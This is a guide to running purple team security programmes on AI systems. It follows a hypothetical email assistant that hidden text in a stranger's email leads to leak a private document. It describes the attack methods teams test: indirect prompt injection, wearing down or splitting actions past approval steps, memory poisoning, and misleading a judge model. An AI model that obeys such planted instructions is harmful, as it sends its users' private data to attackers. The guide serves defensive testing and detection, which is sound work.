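# Purple team programmes for AI security: scheduled assessments, findings registers, repair deadlines and detection rules

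## What is purple teaming, and what changes when the target is an AI system?

Purple teaming is a computer security practice in which the people who simulate attacks on an organisation (the red team) work openly with the people who defend it (the blue team) on the same attacks. The name comes from mixing the two colours. Red and blue date back to Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran for the US military, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Security teams now also use the method on AI systems, such as chat assistants, tools that answer from a company's documents, and programs that act on a user's behalf. In a purple team programme, the two teams test the system on a schedule, record each weakness, give someone a deadline to fix it, and write rules that raise an alert if a real attacker tries the same thing.

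The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attacks on an enterprise. The red team aims to improve the enterprise's security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The blue team defends against real or simulated attacks over a significant period, in realistic working conditions. In a classic red team exercise, nobody warns the blue team, because the exercise is partly a test of whether it will notice the attack.

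In purple teaming, the red team gives up surprise in exchange for faster learning. The *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021), a guide from the attack-simulation software vendor SCYTHE, has the red team show and explain each attack as it happens, while the defenders show how they detect it and respond. If an alert fails to fire, everyone finds out while the person who ran the attack is still there to explain it.

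But an exercise that everybody knows about cannot test whether the defenders would have noticed an attack on their own. The European Central Bank's framework for authorised test attacks on financial firms therefore includes both secret and joint exercises. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), a secret red team phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and a joint exercise follows no more than ten weeks after it ends. Teams may switch to purple teaming during the secret phase only as a last resort, for example when the defenders have uncovered the test and it can no longer continue in secret. One option then is "catch-and-release", in which the blue team reports each suspicious sign over a dedicated channel, the red team confirms whether it was responsible, and the blue team then unblocks the affected account or machine so that the test can continue.

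### From a single test to a programme

Penetration testing is more familiar than purple teaming. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use, to gain assurance about that security. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, part of the British government's manual for digital services, requires a report after every round of testing, with enough detail for the technical team to decide what to fix first. It also tells teams to test frequently as they build, rather than treat testing as a one-off check.

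A report describes one version of a system during one period, and nothing in it makes anybody act on it. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry from a software testers' community, compares a penetration test to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the internal processes work but the finance team still has to keep the books every day. According to SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, now in its fourth version, most purple team exercises also produce "findings, not outcomes", because teams write a report and file it away. The framework is free, but SCYTHE sells a platform and services for running such exercises and offers no figures to support the claim, so "most" deserves some caution. Its five-level maturity scale is still useful for describing how far a team has to go, from ad hoc exercises with no consistent structure to a continuous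 programme whose improvement the team can measure from one quarter to the next.

A programme of that kind has four connected parts. Scheduled assessments, which include joint exercises and automated test runs, reveal weaknesses. Each confirmed weakness becomes a finding in the findings register, a single maintained record of evidence and severity ratings. The severity sets a repair deadline, known as a remediation SLA (service-level agreement), and a named owner is responsible for getting the finding fixed by then. The blue team also writes a detection rule, a tested condition on the system's logs that raises an alert when the same attack appears in live use, and keeps it running if the fix is only partial. The teams use the alerts, and the attacks that raised none, to help choose what to try in the next assessment.

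*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes a version of this cycle in use at Google, where four functions all feed into a fifth, remediation. Vulnerability management continuously scans for known weaknesses, both in ordinary code and in AI training and testing systems. Detection and response looks for attacks that have got past the controls, then contains them. Threat intelligence studies real attackers and their methods, and the red team attacks Google's products and infrastructure.

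The links between these functions matter more than the list. In an example from Grzelak and colleagues, threat intelligence staff identify an attacker and pass its techniques to the red team, which builds test scenarios from them. Vulnerability management then writes automatic tests for the weaknesses the red team found, so the red team can spend its time on new kinds of attack instead of hunting for the same flaws again. The exercises also show the detection staff what new alerts they need for the remaining risk. Grzelak and colleagues call identifying problems "not sufficient", because somebody still has to close the findings. The three describe the practice of their own company, Google, and do not measure how well it works, but their paper is unusually clear about what each function passes to the others.

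### The example: an email assistant

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's entire input is its prompt. Retrieval and agents both give an attacker more to target than a plain chatbot does. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt, so that the model can answer from material that wasn't in its training data. An agent is a system in which the model can also call tools, for example to run a search or send a message. The model receives each result as new input and continues until the task is done.

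A hypothetical email assistant, run by a cloud provider, reads incoming mail, searches company documents and sends mail for the employee who uses it. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains text hidden from human readers that instructs the assistant to find a private document and send it to an outside address. In a purple team exercise, the assistant sends the document in 12 of 40 attempts, and the teams record this as Finding 14.

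The attack is an indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions from an untrusted source in its prompt. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and instead writes something the system will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 NCSC article by David C, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it.

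A jailbreak is a different attack, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that jailbreaks and indirect injections need different defences. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request. In an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate, but the material the agent needs contains a stranger's hidden text. If the email assistant stopped work at every odd message, it would leak no documents, but users wouldn't get their summaries. A test of a fix therefore has to count both the attacks that succeed and the ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

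All three of the assistant's abilities contribute to Finding 14. The assistant reads the attacker's text in incoming mail, finds the private file through document search, and sends the file out by email. Customers buy the product for these same three abilities. Grzelak and colleagues describe the hazard more generally: an agent that manages email could act on hidden instructions with the user's full authority, forwarding sensitive information or deleting data.

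### What changes with AI

The most immediate difference for a tester is that the same input can produce different outputs. Conventional code that passes a test today will usually pass the same test tomorrow. A few good results from a language model give much less assurance, as Grzelak and colleagues warn. The attack in finding 14, for example, works 30% of the time. If each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it three times has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. More repetitions help with this email, but they cannot rule out a failure on another email that an attacker has worded more carefully. The Google paper concludes that automated testing is somewhat less effective here and that red teaming matters more. It also suggests putting conventional software around the model, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs or a short fixed list of permitted tools,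 because engineers can test those parts with conventional methods.

The hidden text works much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and only predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking which passages are data or training the model to give them less weight. Blocking known attack phrases does little, since an attacker can reword the request without limit.

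If wording is a poor guide, the blue team can get more reliable evidence from what the system does. David C recommends logging tool calls along with the model's inputs and outputs, and notes that an attacker will probably need several tries, so failed calls may give early warning.

Updating a model can also change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. He and colleagues retrained two small open models to resist injected instructions, then gave them 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 40% of the tasks before retraining and between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the training method and data. The other fell from 62% to 61% in the best case. A commercial provider's routine update may have smaller effects, but the experiment shows that a change aimed at one behaviour can affect another. Editing the developer's standing instructions can also change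 behaviour, because they are part of every prompt. A test result therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. When any of these changes, the result is out of date, even if the assistant's code is the same.

The last difference is that many of the weaknesses have no patch, which causes the most trouble for a programme built on deadlines. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly solve prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries solved SQL injection. He advises organisations to manage it as a residual risk, and says a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. The following summer, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still called it an "unresolved problem".

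Remediation, strictly, means removing a weakness completely, and Grzelak and colleagues use the word that way when they write of addressing issues permanently. For Finding 14 the owner can probably offer only mitigation, which makes the attack less likely or less harmful but leaves the weakness in place. For example, the assistant could ask the user to approve every message to an outside address. The hidden text would still steer the model, but the document would stay inside the company unless the user approved the message without checking it. A stricter design follows a rule that David C takes from an online discussion between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger may not search the company's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not search them either. That would stop the leak regardless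 of what the hidden text contained, but it would also prevent the assistant from using the company's documents to answer a customer's question, which is a fair part of its purpose.

Most of the email assistant, however, is conventional software, with logins, permissions and a mail server, and flaws there can be patched in the usual ways. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of ordinary cyber red teaming, and that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also examined the non-AI parts of a system. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly object that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and surroundings interact. Finding 14 supports their criticism. Testing the model alone would show that it sometimes obeys text it should ignore, but the leak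 appears only when the model has a search tool and permission to send mail.

### Two meanings of the term

People who work on AI use "purple teaming" for two different activities. Meta helped bring the term into the field in December 2023 with *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, which announced an umbrella project of free tools for developers who build on open models. The first release contained tests of security risks, such as how often a model suggests insecure code, and Llama Guard, a model that checks inputs and outputs for risky content. Meta chose the name because it wanted the project to cover both attack and defence, and it described red and blue teams sharing responsibilities, much as a bank's security staff would.

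The operational programme keeps that older sense. People test a deployed or nearly deployed system and can respond to a finding by changing any part of the system, such as a permission, tool, filter or log. Security frameworks have begun to cover AI targets explicitly. For example, SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4* now includes MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP LLM Top 10, which are public catalogues of AI-specific attacks and risks.

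In the newer sense, purple teaming is a way of training a model. In the loop that He et al. describe, a second model acts as the red team and generates thousands of injections against a sandboxed copy of the agent. The developer keeps the injections that work and retrains the agent on them, rewarding it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The training process serves as the blue team. It has no register, owner or deadline, and it produces a new set of model weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour). However, a red-team model that succeeds more often does not reliably produce a more resistant agent.

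The emails that exposed Finding 14 could serve as examples for retraining the model. But retraining requires access to the weights, and a company that rents its model from a supplier usually has none. It can report the finding and wait for a better model. In the meantime, it can change the permissions, tools and alerts around the model.

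## How does one exercise run, from planning to the last test?

A purple team exercise begins when someone chooses a system to test and ends when the teams hand their results to the people who will act on them. Most of the work in between is preparation. Red team methods already cover much of this work. For example, OWASP's *AI security testing* goes through scope, threats, attack scenarios, execution and risk assessment, in that order. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now offers a manual with eight phases. A purple team exercise adds a step after every attack, in which the two teams check together what the defenders saw.

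### Choosing the system and the people

The exercise lead picks a target from the asset inventory, the organisation's list of the systems it runs. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends starting with the systems most critical to the business and those that handle sensitive data, while also considering what each system can do. It adds that internal applications might be less risky than public-facing ones. The email assistant belongs with the public-facing systems, even though only a customer's own employees can log in to it, because any stranger can get text to it by sending an email.

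Besides a name and version number, the inventory entry should list the agent's plugins, prompt templates, tool descriptions and code. Microsoft's AI red team recommends this for every agent in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). A tool's description becomes part of the model's prompt, so a supplier who edits it can change what the agent does without changing any code. In an early account of its own AI red team, NVIDIA suggests asking during planning who is responsible for the models and whether they would know if someone had changed them. A team that can't answer these questions for the email assistant will struggle to say later which version it tested.

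Six roles cover most exercises, though in a small company one person may fill several.

| Role | What this person or team decides |
|---|---|
| Exercise lead | Which tests to run and in what order; when to pause or stop |
| Red team | Which techniques to try, and how to vary an attack that fails |
| Blue team | How to respond, and which log entries and alerts count as having seen the attack |
| Product engineer | Which copy of the system to test; which changes to try during the exercise, and how to undo them |
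| Model specialist | The model version and settings; how often to repeat each attack; whether a failure comes from the model, its instructions or the text it retrieved |
| Risk owner | Whether the test may go ahead, what is off limits, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The risk owner is the manager responsible for the assistant as a product. Each finding has its own owner, usually someone else, who is responsible for that repair. Whoever runs the attacks should not also decide when to stop them, because a red teamer who is close to succeeding has an incentive to continue. In the ECB's framework, a control team inside the firm makes the decisions during a test, and a separate test manager can invalidate the test if it does not follow the rules.

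Ordinary purple teams have no model specialist. According to NVIDIA, existing attack teams can probably handle reconnaissance and conventional flaws, but machine-learning researchers are better equipped for weaknesses in the model itself. NVIDIA prefers to put both on the same team or on neighbouring ones. The product engineer matters just as much. OWASP expects "purple" or blue teams to do most of the repairs, which doesn't fit the email assistant very well, because the blue team can write an alert but normally can't change which tools the assistant is allowed to call.

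### Working out what could go wrong

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system and who might make it happen. OWASP borrows four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result was good enough. For the email assistant, the product engineer can answer the first question with a drawing. Text comes in from the employee, incoming mail and company documents, and the assistant can search those documents and send mail to anyone. To answer the second question, the team traces a path from each place where an outsider can add text to each place where harm can occur. Finding 14 is on the path that runs from incoming mail through document search to outgoing mail.

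Tracing paths also keeps the team from looking only at the model. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that exposed sensitive data mainly by exploiting weak search permissions rather than the model itself.

Teams can take some of their attacks from MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which now has monthly releases. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a single project with industry. The project also produced practice scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots, with scripts that let a team swap in its own model. Each ATLAS technique has a maturity label based on the evidence behind it. For example, "feasible" means that the technique has worked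 in a research or academic setting (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A team with only a few days can use these labels to test better-established attacks first.

Ideas for tests can also come from experience with similar products. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. In its January 2025 account of that work, Microsoft warned against overlooking old flaws while hunting for new ones. One video-processing application, for instance, contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, with a flaw that could have let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf and so gain higher privileges. Microsoft also concluded that automated tools help teams test at larger scale, but people still have to judge harms in specialised fields and in other cultures.

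The 2026 account is about agents, so it bears more directly on the email assistant. Over twelve months of tests on deployed systems, hidden instructions in outside content remained the most reliable way in. Red teamers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need a review. Some attacks went from an outside message to stolen data with no human action after the user first called the agent. Microsoft rates the frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts, so another company can't estimate odds for its own product from them. These ratings are still a good reason to test approval steps hard, including any that the company adds for Finding 14.

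Many of Microsoft's most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the system was built, often by asking it. The first test for the email assistant can therefore be to ask it directly what tools it has.

### Rules of engagement

The lead and the risk owner then agree in writing on the rules of engagement. These cover the accounts, data and tools the red team may use, the people to call in an emergency and the conditions for stopping.

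For the email assistant, the product engineer sets up a fictional customer company with a few employee accounts. The accounts need the same permissions as real ones, or the exercise will understate the danger. The engineer plants a fake private document containing a unique phrase, and the red team opens an outside mailbox to receive anything that leaks. The mail server blocks every other outside address for these accounts. If another firm supplies the model, the lead also checks that the firm's terms allow the test.

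The stop conditions have to be specific enough that nobody argues about them on the day. The lead halts the exercise if real personal data appears in an output, if a message reaches an address outside the test, or if the assistant makes a change that the engineer can't undo. A real attack is also a good reason to stop, because the blue team needs to respond to it. The ECB allows firms to reveal or postpone a secret test in that case.

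OWASP's safety controls include the ability to roll the system back. For an agent, the rollback has to cover memory as well as settings. Microsoft's red team found that a single successful injection could plant instructions in an agent's persistent memory, which the agent then carried into later sessions. An instruction left behind after an exercise could therefore affect the next user.

### Writing the test case

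A test case is a written plan for one attack, detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. Its core comes from Microsoft's ontology, a fixed set of categories for describing attacks: the actor, the techniques, the weakness in the system and the impact. The first four rows below describe Finding 14 in these categories, and the other rows list what a tester needs to run the test.

| Field | Entry for the attack behind Finding 14 |
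|---|---|
| Actor | A stranger who can send email to an employee and has no other access |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, through hidden text in an incoming message |
| Weakness | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data, and the assistant may search private files and send outside mail while it handles a stranger's message |
| Impact | A private document leaves the company |
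| Steps | The red team sends the message to a test account; a tester asks for a summary of the morning's mail |
| Success | The planted document arrives in the red team's outside mailbox |
| Repetitions | 40, each in a fresh session with an empty memory |

Keeping the technique separate from the weakness helps later because the red team can reword the hidden text many times without changing the weakness. An attack can also use several techniques or, like this one, depend on more than one weakness. Microsoft's categories also include benign actors. For example, a supplier might write "please send us the latest price list" in an honest email, and the assistant might obey without asking the employee.

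The exercise measures success at the mailbox because the assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether the attack worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool call, which a test of its text alone would miss. In this example, the employee may get an excellent summary of the morning's mail even if the attack succeeds. Testing tools are starting to cover agents' actions. PyRIT, Microsoft's free attack toolkit, can score an attack by the agent's tool calls, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs an agent with its tools inside a sandbox.

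*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes tests that would make up the rest of the exercise. Capability probing compares what the agent can do with what its developers have declared, which may reveal an unlisted tool. Boundary tests check whether the agent can be made to exceed its limits, for example by opening a file that the employee has no right to see. In a multi-step chain, the red team plants something in one place, triggers it later and traces how far it spreads. Fuzzing sends the tools malformed or extreme values, or many calls at once.

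The model specialist chooses the number of repetitions. OWASP recommends several attempts per attack and gives 15 as an example. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 46% chance of failing in all 15 attempts and a 13% chance of failing in all 40. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the assistant has a memory, they may not be, because the first email may influence how it treats the second, so the test case requires an empty memory for each attempt. A separate test does not clear the memory and checks whether Monday's email affects Tuesday's summary.

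Teams usually label each technique with its entry in ATLAS, or in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, so that they can compare results between exercises. The label needs a version number, because a team that compares this year's coverage with last year's could easily mistake a renamed category for a change in its defences. The current Purple Team Exercise Framework, version 4, follows ATT&CK version 18, according to SCYTHE. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains that ATT&CK version 19 split the category "Defense Evasion" in two in April. MITRE released version 20 in October with new AI-focused techniques.

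### How much should the defenders know?

In an open exercise, the blue team knows which attack is coming and when. This works well for checking whether a control stopped the attack, whether the logs captured it, and whether an alert fired and was clear. The teams can run many tests in a day and repeat any that gave a confusing result. But an open exercise shows little about how analysts behave without warning.

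A blind exercise can measure what happens on a normal shift, including how long the attack goes unnoticed, whether the analyst understands the alert and whom they call. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU* framework, only the small control team inside the firm knows that a test is under way. SANS's security training course *Red Team Exercises and Adversary Emulation* also has a few people receive daily updates on the red team's actions so that they can limit any harm to the business.

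Keeping the test secret from defenders has drawbacks. Defenders who believe an attack is real may shut down an important service. They may also call the police, in which case the ECB tells the firm to halt the test immediately. If nobody responds to the attack, a blind test may not show why. The cause could be a missing log, a missing alert or an alert that an analyst closed by mistake, and the teams have to review the attack together to find out which.

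Practitioners disagree about which kind of exercise should come first. Two writing for SANS would most likely start a new internal programme with an open exercise, to get a baseline for detection and get the teams working together, and leave the stealthy test for later. The ECB's framework puts the stealthy test first, perhaps because it is for financial firms that already have security teams to test.

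For most AI products, it makes more sense to start with the open exercise. The exercise on the email assistant showed that no alert fires for Finding 14, so a blind test of how analysts respond to one would waste time. Once the blue team has written an alert, a blind repeat can show whether anyone acts on it.

### Running the attack

On the day of the exercise, the red team first sends a harmless message containing a unique phrase. The blue team searches for that phrase in the incoming mail, the text the model received, the tool calls and anything the assistant sent. This check takes a few minutes. Without it, an empty log after an attack could mean that the system doesn't record that kind of event, or that someone had switched the logging off. OWASP recommends logging every prompt at each stage, before and after retrieval, in a form that nobody can alter.

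Each test then follows the order in SCYTHE's *Empowering Cybersecurity Collaboration through PTEF*. The exercise lead presents the attacker and the technique, and everyone discusses which controls they expect to work. The red team then attacks and the blue team responds by its normal process, with both teams sharing their screens. Detection engineering, the work of building and improving alerts, comes after that.

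The discussion is worth having because it makes the defenders commit to a prediction. Suppose the blue team expects the mail filter to flag an outgoing confidential document, but the message comes from an employee's own account through an approved application, and the filter lets it pass. The team has learned something about the filter as well as about the model.

For Finding 14, the red team runs the attack once by hand, then uses a script to repeat it until there are 40 attempts in total. Each time, the script clears the memory, delivers the email, requests the summary and checks the outside mailbox. The document arrives 12 times. Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts, because the script checks only one mailbox and would record a failed attack if the assistant tried to send the document to the wrong address.

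The blue team then finds all 40 attempts in its logs. It has received no alerts.

### Grading the result

Many teams grade a test as a pass or a fail, which hides the difference between an attack that left clear evidence and one that left none. Four outcomes are enough to separate the cases that need different work:

- Prevented: a control stopped the attack before it reached its goal.
- Alerted: the attack reached its goal, and an alert told the defenders about it.
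- Logged without an alert: the attack reached its goal and left evidence in the logs, but nothing drew anyone's attention to it.
- Missed: the attack reached its goal and left no usable evidence.

Commercial exercises collect much the same information. After each action in Secureworks' *Collaborative Adversary Exercise*, the company asks the defenders for sample logs and records whether the activity was logged, whether it matched a known attack signature and whether an alert reached the security team. SCYTHE's current framework uses a finer scale, from 0 for no visibility to 5 for an automated and well-tuned response. This helps teams track progress over several exercises, though a new team may spend a lot of time arguing over whether to score a result 3 or 4.

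An alert is only a partial success. In describing how to review an attack, the ECB distinguishes between alerts that nobody handled properly, responses that didn't work, and responses that closed the attacker's route too late to protect the target. For any test that ends in "alerted", the lead should therefore note how long the alert took and what the analyst did next.

The 12 successful attempts in Finding 14 are easy to grade as "logged without an alert". The other 28 are harder because they failed without a control stopping them. The model didn't carry out the hidden instructions, and an attacker can try again by resending the email. The team therefore records them as failed attempts rather than "prevented", includes them in the total when calculating the attack success rate, and gives the whole test case the same grade as the successful attempts.

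The grade also suggests who has work to do. SCYTHE sorts gaps into five types, from visibility to process, so that each has an obvious person to fix it. Visibility is fine here because the logs contain the incoming message, the document search and the outgoing mail, but no rule connects them. Each event looks normal on its own, since employees ask the assistant to search for files and send mail all day. Microsoft's red team met a similar problem with attacks that spread over several steps. Detecting them required analysis of the agent's behaviour across the whole session, and most of the systems the team tested had no such analysis.

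### Changing something and trying again

Because everyone is in the room, the teams can try an improvement immediately. Microsoft describes repeated rounds of red teaming, measurement and mitigation, which it notes people sometimes call "purple teaming", as a way to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Teams can easily neglect the measurement when an engineer has an idea and time is short. They should change one thing at a time and repeat the same 40 attempts after each change, or they won't know which change affected the results.

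Suppose the product engineer switches on an approval step that makes the employee confirm every message to an outside address. The red team repeats the original attack, then attacks the approval step itself. It might bury the harmful request among a dozen ordinary ones, or word the hidden text so that the assistant describes the message as a routine reply. Microsoft recommends building the approval request from the underlying tool call rather than the agent's own description. The employee would then see the real recipient and the name of the attached file, whatever the hidden text had led the assistant to write.

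The testers also give the assistant ordinary tasks with no attack present. Employees who have to approve forty messages a day will soon stop reading them, and the red team can show that too. A good result at this stage only suggests what to build, so the finding stays open until the engineers finish the change and it passes a retest.

### Handing over

The handover should let someone who missed the exercise repeat it. In Secureworks' version, the final report contains every action with its time, the commands and their output, and the defenders' notes, logs and alerts. For an AI system, the handover also needs the exact configuration, including the model version, the standing instructions, the tools and their descriptions, and the permissions of the test accounts. For Finding 14, the lead adds the transcripts of all 40 attempts, including the failures, and the results of any change the teams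 tried.

The confirmed weakness goes into the findings register. The product engineer takes the attack script, which will become part of the retest. The blue team keeps the log entries from both the attacks and the ordinary tasks, because a new detection rule has to catch the attacks without flagging ordinary use.

Finally, the engineer closes the test accounts to outside mail, deletes the planted document and clears the assistant's memory. In the last test, a tester asks the assistant to find the planted document, and it should find nothing.

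## How often should each kind of assessment run, and what should trigger one early?

The exercise on the email assistant took both teams several days, and its results apply to one configuration of the product. The provider can't repeat it every time an engineer edits a prompt, but it can run low-effort tests constantly and more demanding ones a few times a year, and decide in advance which changes should trigger a test early.

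### Four layers of testing

The cheapest assessment is a set of automated tests that runs on every change before it reaches customers. Many of these tests come from old findings. For example, the script that delivered Finding 14's email 40 times can make ten attempts against each new version. If a change restored the attack's 30% success rate, there would be only a 3% chance that all ten attempts would fail and leave the problem unnoticed. The set also includes ordinary tasks. Grzelak and colleagues recommend attacking the assembled product in a realistic simulated environment.

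Ten attempts will often miss a rarer failure, and no set of old attacks can reveal a completely new failure. Scheduled automated attack runs, the second layer, help with both problems. A tool such as Microsoft's PyRIT generates new wordings and tries each one many times, perhaps overnight. Most of the staff time goes into reading the results and discarding false alarms.

An overnight run can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to grade. Grzelak and colleagues suggest giving a second model a comprehensive description of the desired result and using it as a judge. But they warn that an attacker's text can pass through the first model's answer and mislead the judge. The email assistant's testers can avoid this by checking the outside mailbox for leaks, and use the model judge for less clear-cut questions, such as whether a summary is accurate.

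Joint purple team exercises, the third layer, need the red team, the blue team and a product engineer at the same time, so each attack takes far more staff time than an automated one. The teams should therefore use these exercises to test things a script handles badly, such as whether a tired employee will approve a harmful request.

The fourth layer is independent assessment by people who neither built the product nor defend it. They are more likely to question choices that the regular teams have stopped noticing. For example, a red team that has spent a year testing incoming mail may never have looked at the account the provider's support staff use to read customers' settings.

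### Why a calendar is not enough

Suppose the provider adds an approval step for outgoing mail after a February exercise, and the attack behind Finding 14 stops working. In March, another team lets the assistant create calendar events. A stranger can now use hidden text to tell the assistant to paste the private document into an event and invite an outside guest. If the approval step covers only email, the document leaves the company without anyone approving it. The February result was correct, but the product had no calendar tool then. If the next exercise is in August, the new route could stay open for five months.

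A new model version, an edited system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a wider permission or a new data source can make the last assessment out of date. If the assistant changes in one of these ways every two weeks, a quarterly exercise covers the live version for only about two weeks out of thirteen. Its results may still hold after that, but nobody has tested them on the changed assistant.

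The provider also has to detect changes to the system. A nightly script can record the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and data sources, and compare them with the previous night's record. For models that a company hosts itself, Grzelak and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which show whether anyone has tampered with the model file. Rented models are harder to check because the supplier may update the model without changing its name. The provider should ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates.

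The following triggers would suit a product like the email assistant.

| Trigger | Tests to start |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full automated set with extra repetitions, and an attack run before release; a joint exercise if any attack works clearly more often than before |
| Edited system prompt | The full automated set; an attack run if the edit concerns outside content, approvals or tools |
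| New tool, or a new description of an existing one | Attacks that try to misuse the tool; a joint exercise before release if it can send, delete, pay or run code |
| Wider permission | Attempts to go beyond the new limit; a joint exercise if the assistant gains access to private data or a new way to send it out |
| New data source | An attack run with hidden instructions planted in that source |
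| New or longer-lasting memory | Attacks planted in one session and triggered in a later one |
| Changed logging or alerts | A harmless marked message, then a replay of old attacks to see whether the alerts still fire |
| New public attack on a similar product | An attack run with the same technique; a joint exercise if it works |
| Real attack on the product | A replay on a test copy once the blue team has contained the attack; an independent assessment if the harm was serious |

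Scheduled assessments are still necessary because event triggers can miss new risks. Ten small prompt edits can add up to a new prompt even if none of them seemed worth an attack run. Attackers also invent new methods while the product stays the same.

### What official rules require

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, comes closest to setting a timetable. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives different intervals for four certification classes, longest for Class A and shortest for Class D. The intervals also depend on whether a resource is likely to drift (roughly, to move away from its intended configuration).

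| Longest advised gap between checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Resources unlikely to drift | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Samples of similar machine-based resources | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |

The rules become mandatory for certified providers on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers must look for weaknesses "systematically, persistently, and promptly", but the intervals in the table are only advice. FedRAMP also advises automatic checks on representative samples of new or significantly changed resources. Some related intervals are mandatory. For example, providers must confirm the state of resources that aren't machine-based at least once every three months.

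FedRAMP's rules don't mention AI, but they define detection broadly enough to include penetration tests and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They also count an out-of-date description of a security control as a vulnerability. If the email assistant were part of a certified service, its prompt, tools and permissions would probably count as resources likely to drift, though this is an interpretation of rules for cloud services in general.

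Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), is binding law. It requires selected financial firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, with testers imitating real adversaries on the firm's live systems. The supervising authority may ask for a longer or shorter interval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must take part, including systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test.

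Each test must include a purple team exercise after the secret attack phase. The testers and blue team choose its topics together from the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, anything they couldn't test in secret. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, while the TIBER-EU framework is guidance on how to meet them. A voluntary test that a bank runs between required tests doesn't count towards its three-year duty.

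These tests would be hard to run much more often. A firm has up to six months from notification to submit its scope, and threat research typically takes about four weeks. The attack phase then takes twelve weeks and the purple team exercise up to ten, so the whole process can take about a year, not counting approvals. DORA also requires all but the smallest financial firms to run ordinary tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function (European Union, 2022).

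DORA requires independent testing but lets some firms use their own staff for threat-led tests, provided they bring in external testers for every third one. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use external testers.

Neither Article 26 nor the technical standards mention AI. A threat-led test covers an AI system only if the system supports a function within the test's scope. But the duty can affect AI suppliers that aren't financial firms. If a bank used the email assistant to handle clients' payment instructions, it might include the assistant in its test and would then have to make sure the provider took part. If the test could disrupt the provider's other customers, the provider and the bank could agree on a pooled test, in which the provider hires an external tester and several financial firms take part.

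The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and explicitly excludes AI systems built on them. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. If the email assistant's provider rents its model from one of these companies, the chapter applies to the supplier. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can take enforcement action from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

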